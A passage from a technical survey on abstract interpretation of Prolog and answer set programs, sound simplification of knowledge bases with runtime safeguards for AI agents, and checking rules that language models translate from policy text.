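| 2 | nat | nat + nat = nat | nat |

The second pass changes nothing, so "nat" is a fixpoint and describes every total a list of payments can produce. Because this domain is finite, the passes must end. With intervals, the upper bound would grow in each pass, and PLAI would need widening.

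Suppose another part of the program uses total to add up corrections, some of which are negative. The call description is now "list of int", so PLAI starts a separate computation and infers that T is an int. It keeps both results, a feature known as multivariance. If it merged them, it could infer only that total gives an int for a list of int, and it would lose the guarantee that payments never add up to a negative amount.

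Analyses of this kind run fast on small programs. Arias and Carro timed Ciao's groundness analysis on 24 standard test programs, which took about 42 milliseconds in total. They also rewrote PLAI to handle repetition with tabling, a Prolog technique that stores and reuses the answers to repeated calls. The new version has a third of the code and ran about 30% faster on groundness but 3% slower on a more complex domain.

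### Other properties of logic programs

Types and groundness describe one variable at a time, while sharing analysis looks for variables whose values contain a common free variable. Suppose two claim records, X = claim(ana, H) and Y = claim(ben, H), contain the same household number H, which is still unknown. If the system processes both claims in parallel, each process may try to set H. Proving that two records share no free variable rules out this conflict. Amato and Scozzari note that the basic sharing domain is imprecise, so analysts often combine it with others, such as one that records which variables are free. The combined analysis can be slow. In Arias and Carro's tests, a logic puzzle with many free variables in a single rule took longer to analyse than the other 13 programs put together.

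The result "T is a nat" describes every answer that total returns, but it doesn't show that total terminates, because it would still be correct if some calls ran forever and returned nothing. Le Charlier, Rossi and Van Hentenryck, in *Sequence-Based Abstract Interpretation of Prolog*, therefore describe the sequence of answers to a goal instead of the set. For example, when is_last(X, L) is used to find the last element of a ground list, their analyser reports at least 0 answers, at most 1, and "possible termination". A similar upper limit in the agency's case would show that no claimant receives two different amounts. However, "possible termination" still allows for a call that never ends.

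Sequences also let the analyser account for Prolog's cut, an operator that discards untried alternatives. In one example, a single procedure both compresses and decompresses lists and uses a cut to choose between the two. An analysis that ignores the cut must assume that both branches can run, so it cannot prove that the output is ground.

Cost analysis bounds the resources a goal uses in terms of the size of its input. For a list of n payments, `total` takes n + 1 calls and n additions. *Resource Usage Analysis of Logic Programs via Abstract Interpretation Using Sized Types* (2014) builds such an analysis on PLAI, using types that also include bounds on data size.

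### Comparing assertions with inferred facts

To verify a program, an analyst has to state what the inferred descriptions should be. In Ciao this takes the form of an assertion:

```
:- pred total(L, T) : list(nat, L) => nat(T).
```

The part after the colon is the precondition, which every call must satisfy. The part after the arrow is the postcondition, which must hold whenever such a call succeeds. Assertions are optional, so a programmer can write them for only some predicates.

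After the analysis, Ciao compares each assertion with the inferred facts and gives one of three verdicts. The following are its verdicts on three possible postconditions of total for calls with a list of nat.

| Postcondition | Comparison with the inferred "nat" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| T is a nat | every nat satisfies it | checked |
| T is a name | no nat satisfies it | false |
| T is at most 1,000 | some do and some don't | check |

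"Check" means that the answer is unknown and a run-time test is still needed. The domain may also be unable to express a property exactly. *Hiord* (Ciccalè, Jurjo-Rivas et al., 2025) describes how the analyser then uses two approximations of the property. It compares the inferred facts with an under-approximation to prove the property and with an over-approximation to refute it.

If an assertion is "checked", the programmer can drop the run-time test, provided that the abstract queries covered every way the program will be used. The proof does not cover a program that later calls total with a list of names. A "checked" verdict also does not guarantee termination, since a call that never returns cannot violate its postcondition. If the verdict is "false", the rule and the assertion disagree, and someone has to find out which is wrong. It is also worth confirming that the goal can succeed,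 because a goal with no answers cannot violate the postcondition. If the verdict is "check", the programmer can keep the run-time test, repeat the analysis with a more precise domain or a narrower query, or look for a counterexample by testing.

Keeping the tests can slow a program down. If a program goes through a list recursively and tests at every step that the remainder is still a list, its running time grows with the square of the list's length instead of linearly. Ferreiro, Jurjo-Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstract Call Patterns for Optimizing Run-Time Checks*, therefore try to prove as many properties as possible before the program runs. They count the properties within each assertion individually, so proving one removes its test even if another remains unproven.

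The first improvement lets the analyser learn from run-time tests. A failed test stops the program, so the analyser can assume that the tested property holds in any code that runs after the test. It would be circular to then use that assumption to prove the same property. To avoid this, the analyser also stores the description it had before adding the assertion, and checks the assertion against that description. The second improvement makes a separate copy of a predicate for each kind of call, such as one copy of total for payments and another for corrections.

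| Analysis | 18 classic Prolog programs | 13 modules, including Ciao libraries |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 631 of 700 properties (90%) | 339 of 749 (45%) |
| relying on run-time tests | 653 of 700 (93%) | 446 of 749 (60%) |
| with separate copies by type as well | 1,480 of 1,529 (97%) | 1,156 of 1,542 (75%) |

The first improvement in the library figures is inflated because the ordinary analysis ran out of time on one module with 113 properties, all of which count as unproved. Without that module, the share of properties proved rises only from 53% to 59%. The last row has larger totals because copying a predicate also copies its assertions, so its percentages are not strictly comparable with the others. Some code hardly benefited. In a module for sets, the first two analyses proved none of 46 properties, and the third proved 2 of 49.

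A single unproved property can slow a program greatly. On a program that computes Fourier transforms, the new analysis proved 91 of 95 properties, while an older method based on program transformation proved 92. The extra test made the program 32 times slower, although it was still 12 times faster than with all tests in place. Ferreiro and colleagues blame the widening in the type domain, which lost precision too early.

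The analyser's "checked" verdicts are justified only if the remaining tests stay switched on, because the analysis relies on those tests to stop a faulty run.

### Predicates passed as arguments

Some programs, called higher-order, pass one predicate to another as an argument. The agency might have a general procedure adjust(F, Old, New), where F is whichever rule for changing an amount applies this year. Ordinary assertions can describe Old and New, but not how F must behave. Until recently, Ciao could check assertions about arguments like F only at run time.

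Hiord#, the method of Ciccalè and colleagues, checks them in advance. The programmer writes an assertion with a blank in place of the predicate's name:

```
amount_rule := { :- pred _(X, Y) : nat(X) => nat(Y). }
```

A predicate conforms to amount_rule if adding this assertion to the predicate's own assertions would never produce a new run-time error. Checking that directly would involve every possible query, so Hiord# compares the two sets of assertions in the abstract domain. It sorts predicates into those that certainly conform, those that certainly don't and those it cannot decide. Ciccalè and colleagues prove that both definite answers are correct. Hiord# then builds two ordinary types from the result, one listing the predicates that certainly conform and one that also includes the undecided ones. The existing analyser can then treat "F is an amount_rule" like any other type.

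A predicate that takes a nat and returns a nat conforms to amount_rule, and one that accepts only names does not. If a predicate accepts any integer and always returns zero, its conformance is undecided. It handles every permitted amount correctly, but if the program passes it a negative amount by mistake, it doesn't raise the error that amount_rule requires. The programmer can resolve this by writing a wrapper predicate that accepts only nats and then calls the original.

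To test the method, Ciccalè and colleagues wrote 25 predicates that cover all possible relations between a predicate's assertions and the required ones. Hiord# found that 2 conformed and 7 did not, and left 16 undecided. The set includes every relation, however rare in practice, so these proportions don't predict how often real programs will get a clear answer. In a more realistic example, a web server required a handler that returns one of four fixed responses. The handler had BAD_REQUEST misspelt as BAD_REQ, and Hiord# reported that it did not definitely conform.

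### Loops over default negation

Prolog's default negation works for r1 to r5, where no conclusion depends on its own negation. Answer set programming also gives a meaning to rules where a conclusion depends on its own negation. An answer set is one consistent set of conclusions, and a program may have several or none.

A single new rule is enough to create such a dependence. Suppose the agency decides to treat everyone who isn't suspended as cleared:

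```
r4   suspended(X)  if  under_review(X) and not cleared(X)
     cleared(X)    if  not suspended(X)
```

Dan is eligible and under review. He can be suspended only if he is not cleared, and cleared only if he is not suspended. Each conclusion therefore depends on itself through two negations, which makes this an even loop. The program has two answer sets, one in which Dan is suspended and one in which he is cleared and receives a payment. Both are consistent, so the rules no longer determine whether to pay him.

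An odd loop is worse. Suppose that instead of the rule above, the agency clears suspended people who win an appeal:

```
     cleared(X)    if  suspended(X) and appeal_won(X)
```

If Dan wins, his suspension clears him, and r4 then has no ground for suspending him. But if he isn't suspended, this rule doesn't clear him, so r4 suspends him. The chain contains one negation, and no consistent set of conclusions exists. Since an answer set has to cover the whole theory, the system can no longer conclude anything about Ana or Ben either. (The agency's mistake was to leave out time: the appeal comes after the suspension.)

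A loop without negation, such as the one between "registered" and "insured", is a positive loop. It supports no conclusions, as in the least fixpoint.

Most ASP systems first replace the variables in a program with every possible constant. The system s(CASP) avoids this and works backwards from a goal, as Prolog does. To answer a negated goal it uses dual rules, which state when a conclusion does not hold. For "pay", whose only rules are r3 and r5, they are:

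```
not pay(X)   if  fails3(X) and fails5(X)
fails3(X)    if  not eligible(X)
fails3(X)    if  eligible(X) and suspended(X)
fails5(X)    if  not emergency(X)
```

The compiler produces these rules automatically. It treats the rules for "pay" as a complete definition, negates it, and applies De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (A and B)" into "not A or not B". If a variable occurs only in the conditions, the dual rule must cover every value of that variable, which it does with an operator called forall. For example, if a claimant is verified when some document D of hers is valid, she is not verified only when every D fails that test.

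### Adapting PLAI to s(CASP)

Since s(CASP) works from a goal, as Prolog does, a Prolog analyser is a natural starting point. Jurjo-Rivas, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An Approach to the Abstract Interpretation of Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming*, extend one such analyser, PLAI, to programs with dual rules. The main change is that PLAI compares each new goal with the chain of goals that led to it and counts the negations in between.

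An abstract goal stands for many actual goals, so the analyser usually can't determine whether a loop will occur. It can do so only if both occurrences of the goal are ground. Otherwise, it has to allow for either outcome.

| Loop | How the analysis continues |
|---|---|
| certain positive or odd loop | returns "none", because s(CASP) abandons this attempt |
| certain even loop | equates the goal with its earlier occurrence and returns the result |
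| possible even loop | computes that result and the ordinary one, and joins them |
| possible odd loop, or no loop | analyses the rules in the ordinary way |

The treatment of a possible odd loop is safe because such a loop can only remove answers, and the ordinary result covers all those that remain. For a forall, the analyser examines the inner goal assuming nothing about its variables. If the goal can never succeed, the forall fails. Otherwise, the description stays the same, since a forall doesn't assign values to variables.

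These arguments make the individual steps plausible, but Jurjo-Rivas and colleagues neither state nor prove a soundness theorem for the modified algorithm. Earlier proofs for PLAI cover only programs without loops over negation. Until someone proves such a theorem, a "checked" verdict from this analysis has weaker support than one for an ordinary Prolog program.

### Faster evaluation of dual rules

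Jurjo-Rivas and colleagues use their analysis mainly to make s(CASP) faster, not to verify user-written properties. Their first application concerns forall, which checks that a goal holds for every value of a variable. s(CASP) finds an answer, works out which values it leaves uncovered, and continues with those. An answer with n constraints can leave up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to examine, such as seven for the three constraints A > 5, A < 10 and B ≥ 0.

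The current procedure reduces this number to n by assuming that all the variables are linked. It doesn't support a rule with conditions X < Y and Z < T, where the variables form two separate pairs. Jurjo-Rivas and colleagues designed an abstract domain, Shared-Constraints, that records the groups of variables that a constraint may link. For instance, from X > R, R > Y and Z ≠ a, it derives that X and Y belong together and that Z is in its own group. The compiler can then handle each group separately.

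Three procedures were compared on ten programs: the original (which does not support linked variables), the current one, and the new one with groups. These are the total times for six of the programs, in milliseconds.

| Program | Original | Current | With groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| tap-1 | 680 | 263,350 | 1,000 |
| light-2 | 310 | 1,940 | 770 |
| light-4 | 420 | wrong answer | 1,060 |
| light-3 | 200 | 190 | 470 |
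| graph-0 | 15,939 | 1,400 | 1,910 |
| graph-1 | 8,950 | 790 | 8,950 |

The tap and light programs model how a tap or a lamp changes over time and contain complex foralls. In tap-1, 11 of the 12 foralls cover at least two variables, but only 3 involve variables that may be linked, so the current procedure does much unnecessary work. Grouping also corrected the wrong answer in light-4.

However, four of the ten programs ran more slowly with groups than with the current procedure. The largest slowdown was in graph-1, a graph-colouring program, which took about 11 times as long and returned 30 answers instead of 3. Jurjo-Rivas and colleagues describe such additional answers as correct but partly redundant. The analysis always took less than 20 milliseconds, so it does not explain the slowdowns. A compiler could probably avoid some of them by grouping variables only where a program has complex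 foralls.

In the second application, the compiler uses type information to replace general rules with specific ones. For a graph with five nodes and three colours, it turned the rule "a node has a colour unless it has another colour" into separate rules for particular nodes and colours. This cut the time to compute 150 answers from 80 seconds to 65, including 0.2 seconds for the specialisation.

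### Proving that an odd loop cannot occur

The third application comes closest to verification. When the compiler finds a rule that might form an odd loop, it adds a consistency check that s(CASP) has to carry out with each query. Many of these checks are unnecessary, because the loop exists only in the text of the rules. Jurjo-Rivas and colleagues give this example:

```
initial_node(a)
edge(a, b)    edge(a, c)    edge(b, d)    edge(c, d)

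path_disc(X, Y)  if  edge(X, Z) and not path_disc(Z, Y)
```

The last rule never loops through its own negation, although it appears to. A loop would need a chain of calls that returns to its starting node, but every call moves along an edge, and no route in this graph leads back to an earlier node.

The analyser has to establish this from types. Without a query, it must assume that X can be anything, including any possible value of Z, when the program calls path_disc. The compiler therefore keeps the check, which is a false alarm.

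In the query "initial_node(X) and path_disc(X, Y)", the first condition gives X the value a. The edges from a lead to b and c, where the rule calls the negation of path_disc. The dual rule follows the edges from there to d and calls path_disc again. So the program only calls path_disc with X equal to a or d. The call from d fails because no edge leaves d, and the successful call from a gives Z the value b or c. Since {a, d} and {b, c} have no element in common, the negated call can never match the original one. The compiler confirms that this also holds for every other call that could take part in the loop, and then leaves out the check.

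The proof is valid only for this query, so a different starting point needs a new analysis. If the compiler removed a needed check, s(CASP) could return answers from a theory that has no answer set. The missing soundness theorem therefore matters more here than in the other two applications, where one can at least compare the answers with those of the unmodified program.

The same reasoning could clear the agency's appeal rule. If Dan and Gita are the only people under review and only Hugo has won an appeal, nobody can complete the loop. The agency would still do better to correct the rule, because the proof will fail as soon as Dan wins an appeal.

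### Other ways to approximate answer sets

Jurjo-Rivas and colleagues compare their work with several other approaches, including that of Saribatur and Eiter, who replace the program with a smaller one whose answer sets over-approximate those of the original. One way to do this is to shrink the domain, for instance by letting one representative stand for all claimants under review. If only some of those claimants have been cleared, the smaller program must allow the representative to be either cleared or not cleared, or it would miss answer sets of the original.

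If the smaller program has no answer set, the original has none either, and the remaining parts help explain the contradiction. If the smaller program does have an answer set, it may be spurious. This method is suited to checking whether a theory is consistent and, if not, explaining why. PLAI is better at describing which values a particular query can produce, and it can reuse the domains researchers have already built for Prolog.

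Costantini represents a program by a cycle graph, whose nodes are the program's loops and whose edges are the connections between them. An analyst can determine from the graph whether the program has any answer sets, without computing values or the answer sets themselves. The graph for the agency's theory would contain the odd loop between "suspended" and "cleared", and the analyst would have to ask what can make it harmless. Another rule could do so by clearing everyone who wins an appeal, whether or not they are suspended. Dan would then be cleared independently of the loop, r4 would no longer suspend him, and the theory would have an answer set again.

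## Simplifying a knowledge base without adding false conclusions

An analyst who lets one representative stand for many claimants is simplifying deliberately. AI systems also simplify their knowledge in everyday use, often without anyone analysing the effect. An assistant for the benefits agency might index only part of the guidance, reduce each case file to a few status fields, and pass only some of those fields to a language model. These steps drop some claims and merge others.

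In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) examine how simplifying a knowledge base affects a system's conclusions. The title comes from Magritte's painting of a pipe and reflects the idea that a message represents a fact but is not the fact itself. They show that dropping rules can only lose conclusions, while merging claims can create new ones. As before, C(B), the closure of B, is the set of facts B plus everything derived from it.

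### Dropping rules

Suppose the assistant leaves out r5, the rule on emergencies. It can no longer derive Cleo's payment, but whatever it still derives also follows from the full rules, because they contain every chain of rules in the smaller theory. The smaller theory is therefore an under-approximation. Any conclusion the assistant derives from it is safe, but a conclusion it can't derive may still follow from the full rules, so it must not tell Cleo that no rule entitles her to a payment.

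This guarantee requires monotone inference. In Alglave and Cousot's theories, every claim c has an explicit negation ¬c, which the rules must derive like any other claim. Failing to derive c does not count as ¬c. The agency's rules use default negation, so dropping a rule can add a conclusion. For example, Dan is eligible, under review and not cleared. Without r4, nothing suspends him, so he is paid under r3. To apply these results to r1 to r5, the agency could first use the full rules to compute who is suspended, then add "not suspended" to the simplified theory as an explicit fact for everyone else.

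### Merging claims

A small example has four claims and two rules:

```
b  if  a
d  if  c
```

From a, these rules derive b and nothing else. Now suppose the system stores b and c as a single item, bc:

```
bc  if  a
d   if  bc
```

With these rules d follows from a, because the merge has joined two rules that had no connection before.

For the agency, a could be "the claimant uploaded a payslip", b "a payslip is on file", c "an officer has checked the payslip" and d "the income is confirmed". If the case summary uses one field, "payslip: yes", for both b and c, then uploading a payslip is enough to confirm an income. Alglave and Cousot give a parallel example from a passport application. An interface shows "picture present" both for a candidate picture and for one that has passed its checks, so the merged rules treat any candidate picture as usable.

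Merging does not lose any conclusion, though. Write [x] for the group of claims merged with x, α(B) for the groups that have a member in B, and C♯ for the closure under the merged rules. (The map α is half of a Galois connection; the other half turns groups back into their members.) Then for every B

α(C(B)) ⊆ C♯(α(B))

When B is {a}, the left side contains [a] and [b], and the right side contains [d] as well, so merging over-approximates. A system that drops some rules and merges some claims can lose true conclusions and gain false ones, so its result is not guaranteed to be either an under-approximation or an over-approximation.

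### Testing a merge for stability

Alglave and Cousot call a set of rules stable under a merge if it passes the following test. Take any rule and replace each of its premises with any claim from the same group. From the replacements, the original rules must still derive the rule's conclusion, or another claim in the conclusion's group. For the example, this takes three closure computations:

| Rule | Premise used | Closure | Must contain | Result |
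|---|---|---|---|---|
| b if a | a | {a, b} | b or c | pass |
| d if c | c | {c, d} | d | pass |
| d if c | b | {b} | d | fail |

The last row makes the rules unstable and shows the problem, which is that b has replaced c without leading to d.

By the theorem, the rules are stable if and only if α(C(B)) = C♯(α(B)) for every set of facts B. In abstract interpretation, a merge with this property is called complete.

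The proof uses the closed sets from the first section. Suppose the rules are stable, and consider the set of groups that have a member in C(B). If all the premises of a merged rule are in this set, each has a member in C(B), so by stability C(B) also contains a member of the conclusion's group. The set is therefore closed under the merged rules, and C♯(α(B)), as the smallest closed set containing α(B), can't contain anything outside it. Conversely, a failed test gives a counterexample. Starting from B = {b}, the merged rules derive [d] but the original rules do not.

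Even under stability, deriving a group from the merged rules guarantees only that at least one of its members follows from the original rules. The system can't determine which one.

The number of closures to compute is at most |R| × kᵐ, where |R| is the number of rules, m is the largest number of premises in any rule, and k is the size of the largest group that contains a premise. In the example, the bound is 2 × 2¹ = 4, and the actual number is 3. For short rules and small groups, the number grows only in proportion to |R|. But a single rule with ten premises, each in a group of five, can require 5¹⁰ closures, or almost ten million.

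Knowledge often goes through several merges, for instance when one program extracts claims from documents and another summarises them for a language model. If the first merge is stable, an engineer can test the second without access to the original rules, using only the once-merged ones. If both tests succeed, the combined merge is also exact.

A coarse merge can also be stable when a finer one is not. For example, given the single rule "b if a" and an unrelated claim e, merging a with e is unstable because e does not lead to b. Merging a, e and b is stable because every replacement for a is already in the same group as the conclusion b. The merged theory is exact but of little use, because it can no longer distinguish the three claims.

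### How merging can create a contradiction

Since a claim and its negation are separate, a theory may derive only the claim, only its negation, both or neither. This four-status scheme goes back to the logicians Nuel Belnap and Michael Dunn.

| Status of "Dan is cleared" | Claim derived | Negation derived |
|---|---|---|
| justified | yes | no |
| refuted | no | yes |
| both | yes | yes |
| neither | no | no |

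A contradiction about Dan doesn't by itself affect the conclusions about Ana, whereas an odd loop in answer set programming leaves the whole theory without an answer set. A claim is justified only if it can be derived and its negation cannot. Computing the closure of a finite theory checks both conditions, but for an infinite theory, no procedure can in general confirm that the negation never follows.

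Merging two claims also merges their negations, which can produce a contradiction that was not in the original theory. Suppose a passport app stores a clear scan and a blurred scan as the same thumbnail. "The clear scan is usable" and "the blurred scan is not usable" are both true. After the merge, the theory contains "the scan is usable" and its negation. Testing for stability would not detect the contradiction, because the example has no rules and is therefore stable.

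Some statuses in the simplified theory still support conclusions about the original. If a merged claim has the status "neither", so did every claim in its group. If it is justified, no claim in the group had a derivable negation, and under stability at least one of them was justified. If its status is "both", the contradiction may come from the sources or from the merging, so anyone who finds a contradiction in a summarised knowledge base should check the merges before blaming the sources.

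### The coarsest merge that keeps chosen answers exact

Stability covers every group the rules can derive, but an application usually needs answers to only a few questions, and it needs them about particular claims. Alglave and Cousot therefore let the application choose a set of queries Q, which must include the negation of each query, and specify which merges it permits at all. Two claims x and y then go into the same group exactly when

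- the application permits the merge,
- adding x to any set of facts gives the same answers in Q as adding y, and
- the same is true of ¬x and ¬y.

A permitted merge provably keeps the answers in Q exact if and only if it joins no other pairs. There is therefore a single coarsest merge that keeps these answers exact, and it preserves all four statuses of every query.

If no rule has more than one premise, this merge takes only polynomial time to construct. Adding x to a set of facts then contributes C({x}) and nothing else, whatever the other facts are, so it is enough to compute one closure for each claim and each negation. Here are the answers for the two-rule example with Q = {d, ¬d}:

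| Claim x | Answers from x | Answers from ¬x |
|---|---|---|
| a | none | none |
| b | none | none |
| c | d | none |
| d | d | ¬d |

The system can merge a and b, whose rows are identical, but not b and c. It also can't merge c and d. Both give the answer d, but merging them would make ¬c count as ¬d.

An unstable merge can still keep the chosen answers exact. Suppose a passport picture can go through either of two checks. Each establishes that the picture is usable and issues its own certificate. If usability is the only query, the app can store both checks as one status, as long as it keeps unchecked pictures separate. This merge is unstable because neither check produces the other's certificate, but the answer about usability is still exact. If a later step relies on a particular certificate, the app has to add that certificate to Q, and the construction will then keep the checks separate.

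When a rule has two or more premises, the effect of adding x depends on which other facts are present. The direct method checks all 2ⁿ sets of facts, where n is the number of claims including negations. The four claims in the example and their negations already give 256 sets. Alglave and Cousot prove that deciding whether a single permitted merge is safe is coNP-complete. A set of facts showing that the merge is unsafe can be checked quickly, but a method that always decided the question in polynomial time would imply P = NP. The result holds even when the rules contain no cycle, no rule has more than two premises, and Q consists of one query and its negation.

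The proof encodes a logical formula as rules. A chain of rules leads from a claim x to the query, with one link for each variable, and each link applies only if the facts include a choice of "true" or "false" for its variable. Other rules derive the query without x if the choices conflict or make the formula false. Adding x therefore changes the answer only if the facts contain choices that satisfy the formula. Another claim, y, appears in no rule, so adding it never changes the answer. Merging x and y is safe exactly when the formula can't be satisfied, and deciding that is a standard coNP-complete problem.

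This is a worst-case result, and real rule bases may be much easier. Alglave and Cousot report no experiment on a real rule base, and their software does not implement the construction, so its performance in practice is still unknown.

### A successful check that outlives an edit

Facts also change over time, and a stored claim may refer to something that no longer exists. In Alglave and Cousot's main example, an agent helps Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her picture and form, Oma confirms the draft, and the agent records that the draft is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The message "readiness check passed" is still in the agent's context and still true of the old draft, but it does not justify treating the new draft as ready.

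If the agent stored "form complete" without recording which draft it checked, it would merge the claims about the two drafts. The example includes a deliberately faulty rule that makes this mistake, concluding from the checks on the old draft that the new one is ready.

To catch such errors, the framework distinguishes three knowledge bases: the accepted rules and facts of the domain, what the system extracted from its sources, and the messages in the agent's current context. A claim is reliable only if the system asserts it in a message, it or its representation has the status "justified" in all three knowledge bases, and the source supports the claim itself, not just another member of its group. The faulty rule puts "the new draft is ready" into the context, but the claim has the status "neither" in the other two knowledge bases.

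A reliable claim is not enough to justify an action, so a safeguard separately checks the claim, the evidence, the authority and the action before the agent acts. The table shows the results when the agent tries to use the old records to mark the edited draft as ready.

| Check | Requirement | Result for the edited draft |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | every claim asserted or required is reliable | fails, because nothing outside the context justifies "the new draft is ready" |
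| Evidence | every claim that needs evidence has a record that no later event has invalidated | fails, because the edit invalidated the form check and the agent cites no evidence about the new draft |
| Authority | the necessary permissions are on record | fails, because Oma has not confirmed the new draft |
| Action | the policy permits the requested change, and the recorded result matches it | passes |

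The same checks apply to output from a neural network. In the example, before any edit, a toy network can return either "the old draft is ready" or "the new draft is ready" from the same context. The safeguard accepts the message about the old draft and rejects the other as unsupported.

According to *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026), agent frameworks commonly treat every tool result as an observation, whether the tool reads a database or asks a language model to generate a statement. By contrast, in Alglave and Cousot's model, only services such as scanners and database readers can observe the world, and even their messages must pass the checks.

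The safeguard keeps every action of the system within the application's policy if it accepts only steps that pass the checks, the policy permits every step that passes, and the event records match what the components did. The safeguard does not control Oma's own actions.

### When a safeguard can be exact

A safeguard is sound if it accepts only steps that pass the checks, and exact if it also accepts every step that does. A safeguard that rejects every step is sound, so soundness alone does not make a safeguard useful. Exactness depends on what the safeguard can observe.

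Suppose Oma edits her form just before the agent marks the old draft as ready, and nothing records the edit. The request would have been acceptable without the edit, but now it isn't, because the old draft is no longer current. If the safeguard can check only the readiness service, which returns the same result in both cases, it has to make the same decision in both. To be sound, it must reject the request even when there was no edit. Further reasoning over the same records can't reveal the edit. Adding a service that detects edits lets the safeguard tell the two cases apart, so it can be exact.

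Alglave and Cousot prove this in general. Given a set of possible situations, the most permissive sound safeguard accepts an observation only if the step passes the checks in every situation that would produce it. This safeguard is exact if and only if situations that produce the same observation always require the same decision. Adding impossible situations to the set can only cause more rejections, so over-approximating what can happen is safe here too.

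A safeguard that explains its rejections needs still more information, because the reason it gives must be true in every situation that matches the observation. Deciding whether some set of at most k services is enough for exactness is also NP-complete, even if each service reports only yes or no.

### What the Lean, Z3 and OCaml artefacts establish

Alglave and Cousot support the framework with three kinds of software. One is Lean, a proof assistant, which they used to check encodings of their theorems, including the one on the coarsest merge. The polynomial algorithm for one-premise rules and the coNP-completeness result have only conventional written proofs.

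Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas with arithmetic and similar theories can all be true at once. It confirmed 110 judgements about the passport example by showing that the negation of each contradicts the encoded facts. When the researchers deleted the fact that the edit invalidates the form check, exactly the three judgements that depend on it failed. These results hold for the encoded example, and no program has checked that the encoding matches the definitions in the paper.

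The third artefact is an OCaml library that applies the checks at run time. In one trial, it allowed a confirmed passport form to be exported as a PDF and blocked the export of a form edited after confirmation. Checks on permissions and on the accuracy of the event record would have allowed both exports. Another trial applied different checks to eight constructed cases, three valid and five invalid.

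| Check applied | Valid cases admitted | Invalid cases admitted |
|---|---|---|
| correct data type only | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| permission and accurate event record | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| pattern of events only | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| all checks | 3 of 3 | 0 of 5 |

Eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate. They also don't show that every part of the framework is necessary, because with any one of its five acceptance checks removed (counting the claim check as two), the others still blocked every invalid case. The safeguard looks fast, taking a median of 93 microseconds for a record of 304 events, but this excludes the time to build the record and check the event pattern. The trials used only synthetic cases and no live language model, so they can't show how often the safeguard would wrongly block or admit a step in practice.

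### What the application must supply

The framework computes what follows from its inputs but does not verify the inputs. The application has to supply the domain rules, an interpretation of each message, a record of which sources support which claims, and the policy on permitted actions.

For the benefits agency, the domain rules would be a correct version of r1 to r5. The interpretation would specify, for instance, that "cleared: yes" in Dan's file refers to his current review and not to an earlier one. The agency would also have to justify treating a scanned letter as support for that claim. It would need a policy on whether emergency payments continue during a review, which the conflict over r5 left open. If any of these inputs is wrong, the checks can succeed even though the payment is a mistake.

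An application can supply two approximate knowledge bases instead of the exact domain rules. The lower one derives only conclusions that are certainly correct, and the upper one derives every conclusion that might be correct. If the agency's lawyers disagree about whether a lodger's rent counts as income, the lower base would contain only conclusions that hold under both readings, and the upper base would contain those that hold under either. A claim is justified under every reading if the lower base derives it and the upper base does not derive its negation. A claim that fails this test may still be correct, but the safeguard has no grounds for accepting a step that relies on it.

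## Checking rules that a language model has translated from text

The agency's domain rules usually start as a policy document in English. Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of such text into formal logic, usually by a language model. A solver cannot detect a wrong translation, so at least one check has to compare the formal rules with the English text.

### From a policy document to a formal theory

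The procedure has seven steps. An engineer chooses a vocabulary, a language model translates each rule into it, and a parser checks the syntax. A solver then checks that the rules can all be true at once and compares independent translations of the same text. Finally, the engineer tests what the rules imply in particular cases, and someone who knows the policy reviews them.

The vocabulary limits what the translated rules can express. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "Every student passed some exam". A translator can use a relation between students and exams, a single property "passed some exam", or a relation that includes grades. All three are acceptable, but the single property cannot record which exam a student passed, and only the last can express a grade. In the agency's rules,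 "cleared" applies to a person, so the theory cannot distinguish a clearance in the current review from an old one, however well the model translates the rules. Brunello and colleagues found no work that directly evaluates the quality of a vocabulary.

Syntax errors are easier to deal with because the solver rejects a malformed formula and the model uses the error message to correct it. VERIMED, the system presented in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026), allows five such retries. It translates safety requirements for medical devices and then sends an SMT solver four kinds of query. In the table, C stands for background facts such as "flow rates are never negative", and the requirement being checked has the form "if p, then q".

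| Audit | What the solver tries to satisfy | Meaning if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | C and all requirements | the requirements contradict each other |
| Vacuousness | C and p | the requirement never applies |
| Violatability | C, p and not q | the background facts alone enforce the requirement |
| Redundancy | C, all other requirements, p and not q | the other requirements enforce it |

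Hall and Eiers applied these queries to 64 requirements for a hemodialysis machine. The requirements were consistent and none was vacuous, but two were redundant. One of these covers venous pressure below its lower limit, which cannot occur in the model because another requirement says the pressure must stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. Low pressure can still occur in a faulty machine, so deleting the redundant requirement could remove a protection. They recommend reviewing requirements that are found to be redundant.

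Consistency is a weak test for rules like the agency's. Setting every statement to true satisfies r1 to r5, because each rule requires only that its conclusion be true when its conditions are. Even if the engineer adds a ban on paying suspended people, the solver can satisfy all the rules by assuming there are no claimants. The conflict between r4 and r5 appears only when the engineer adds a specific case, such as Cleo with an emergency and an uncleared review.

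### One sentence with two meanings

Suppose the guidance reads "Carers and residents with an income of at most 20,000 are eligible". The income limit may apply only to residents, as in r1 and r2, or to carers as well. Here are both readings in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, which puts each operator before its arguments:

```
(declare-const resident Bool)
(declare-const carer Bool)
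(declare-const income Int)

(define-fun A () Bool
  (or carer (and resident (<= income 20000))))
(define-fun B () Bool
  (and (or carer resident) (<= income 20000)))

(assert (>= income 0))
(assert (not (= A B)))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The last assertion is true only for a person whom the two formulas treat differently. The solver returns "sat", meaning that such a person exists, and gives an example, such as a non-resident carer with an income of 20,001. She is eligible under reading A but not under reading B. If the engineer asks for someone who is eligible under B but not under A, the solver returns "unsat", so the readings differ only on carers with incomes above 20,000. An official who knows no logic can decide whether those carers should qualify.

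VERIMED automates this comparison. It has a language model translate each requirement five times, at a setting that makes its output more varied, and tests every pair of formulas for equivalence. One requirement, for example, gives a temperature range from 33°C to 40°C. Some translations include both end points, some exclude both, and some include only 40°C. The solver returns 33°C and 40°C as the values on which the translations disagree, and the model uses them to rewrite the requirement with explicit limits.

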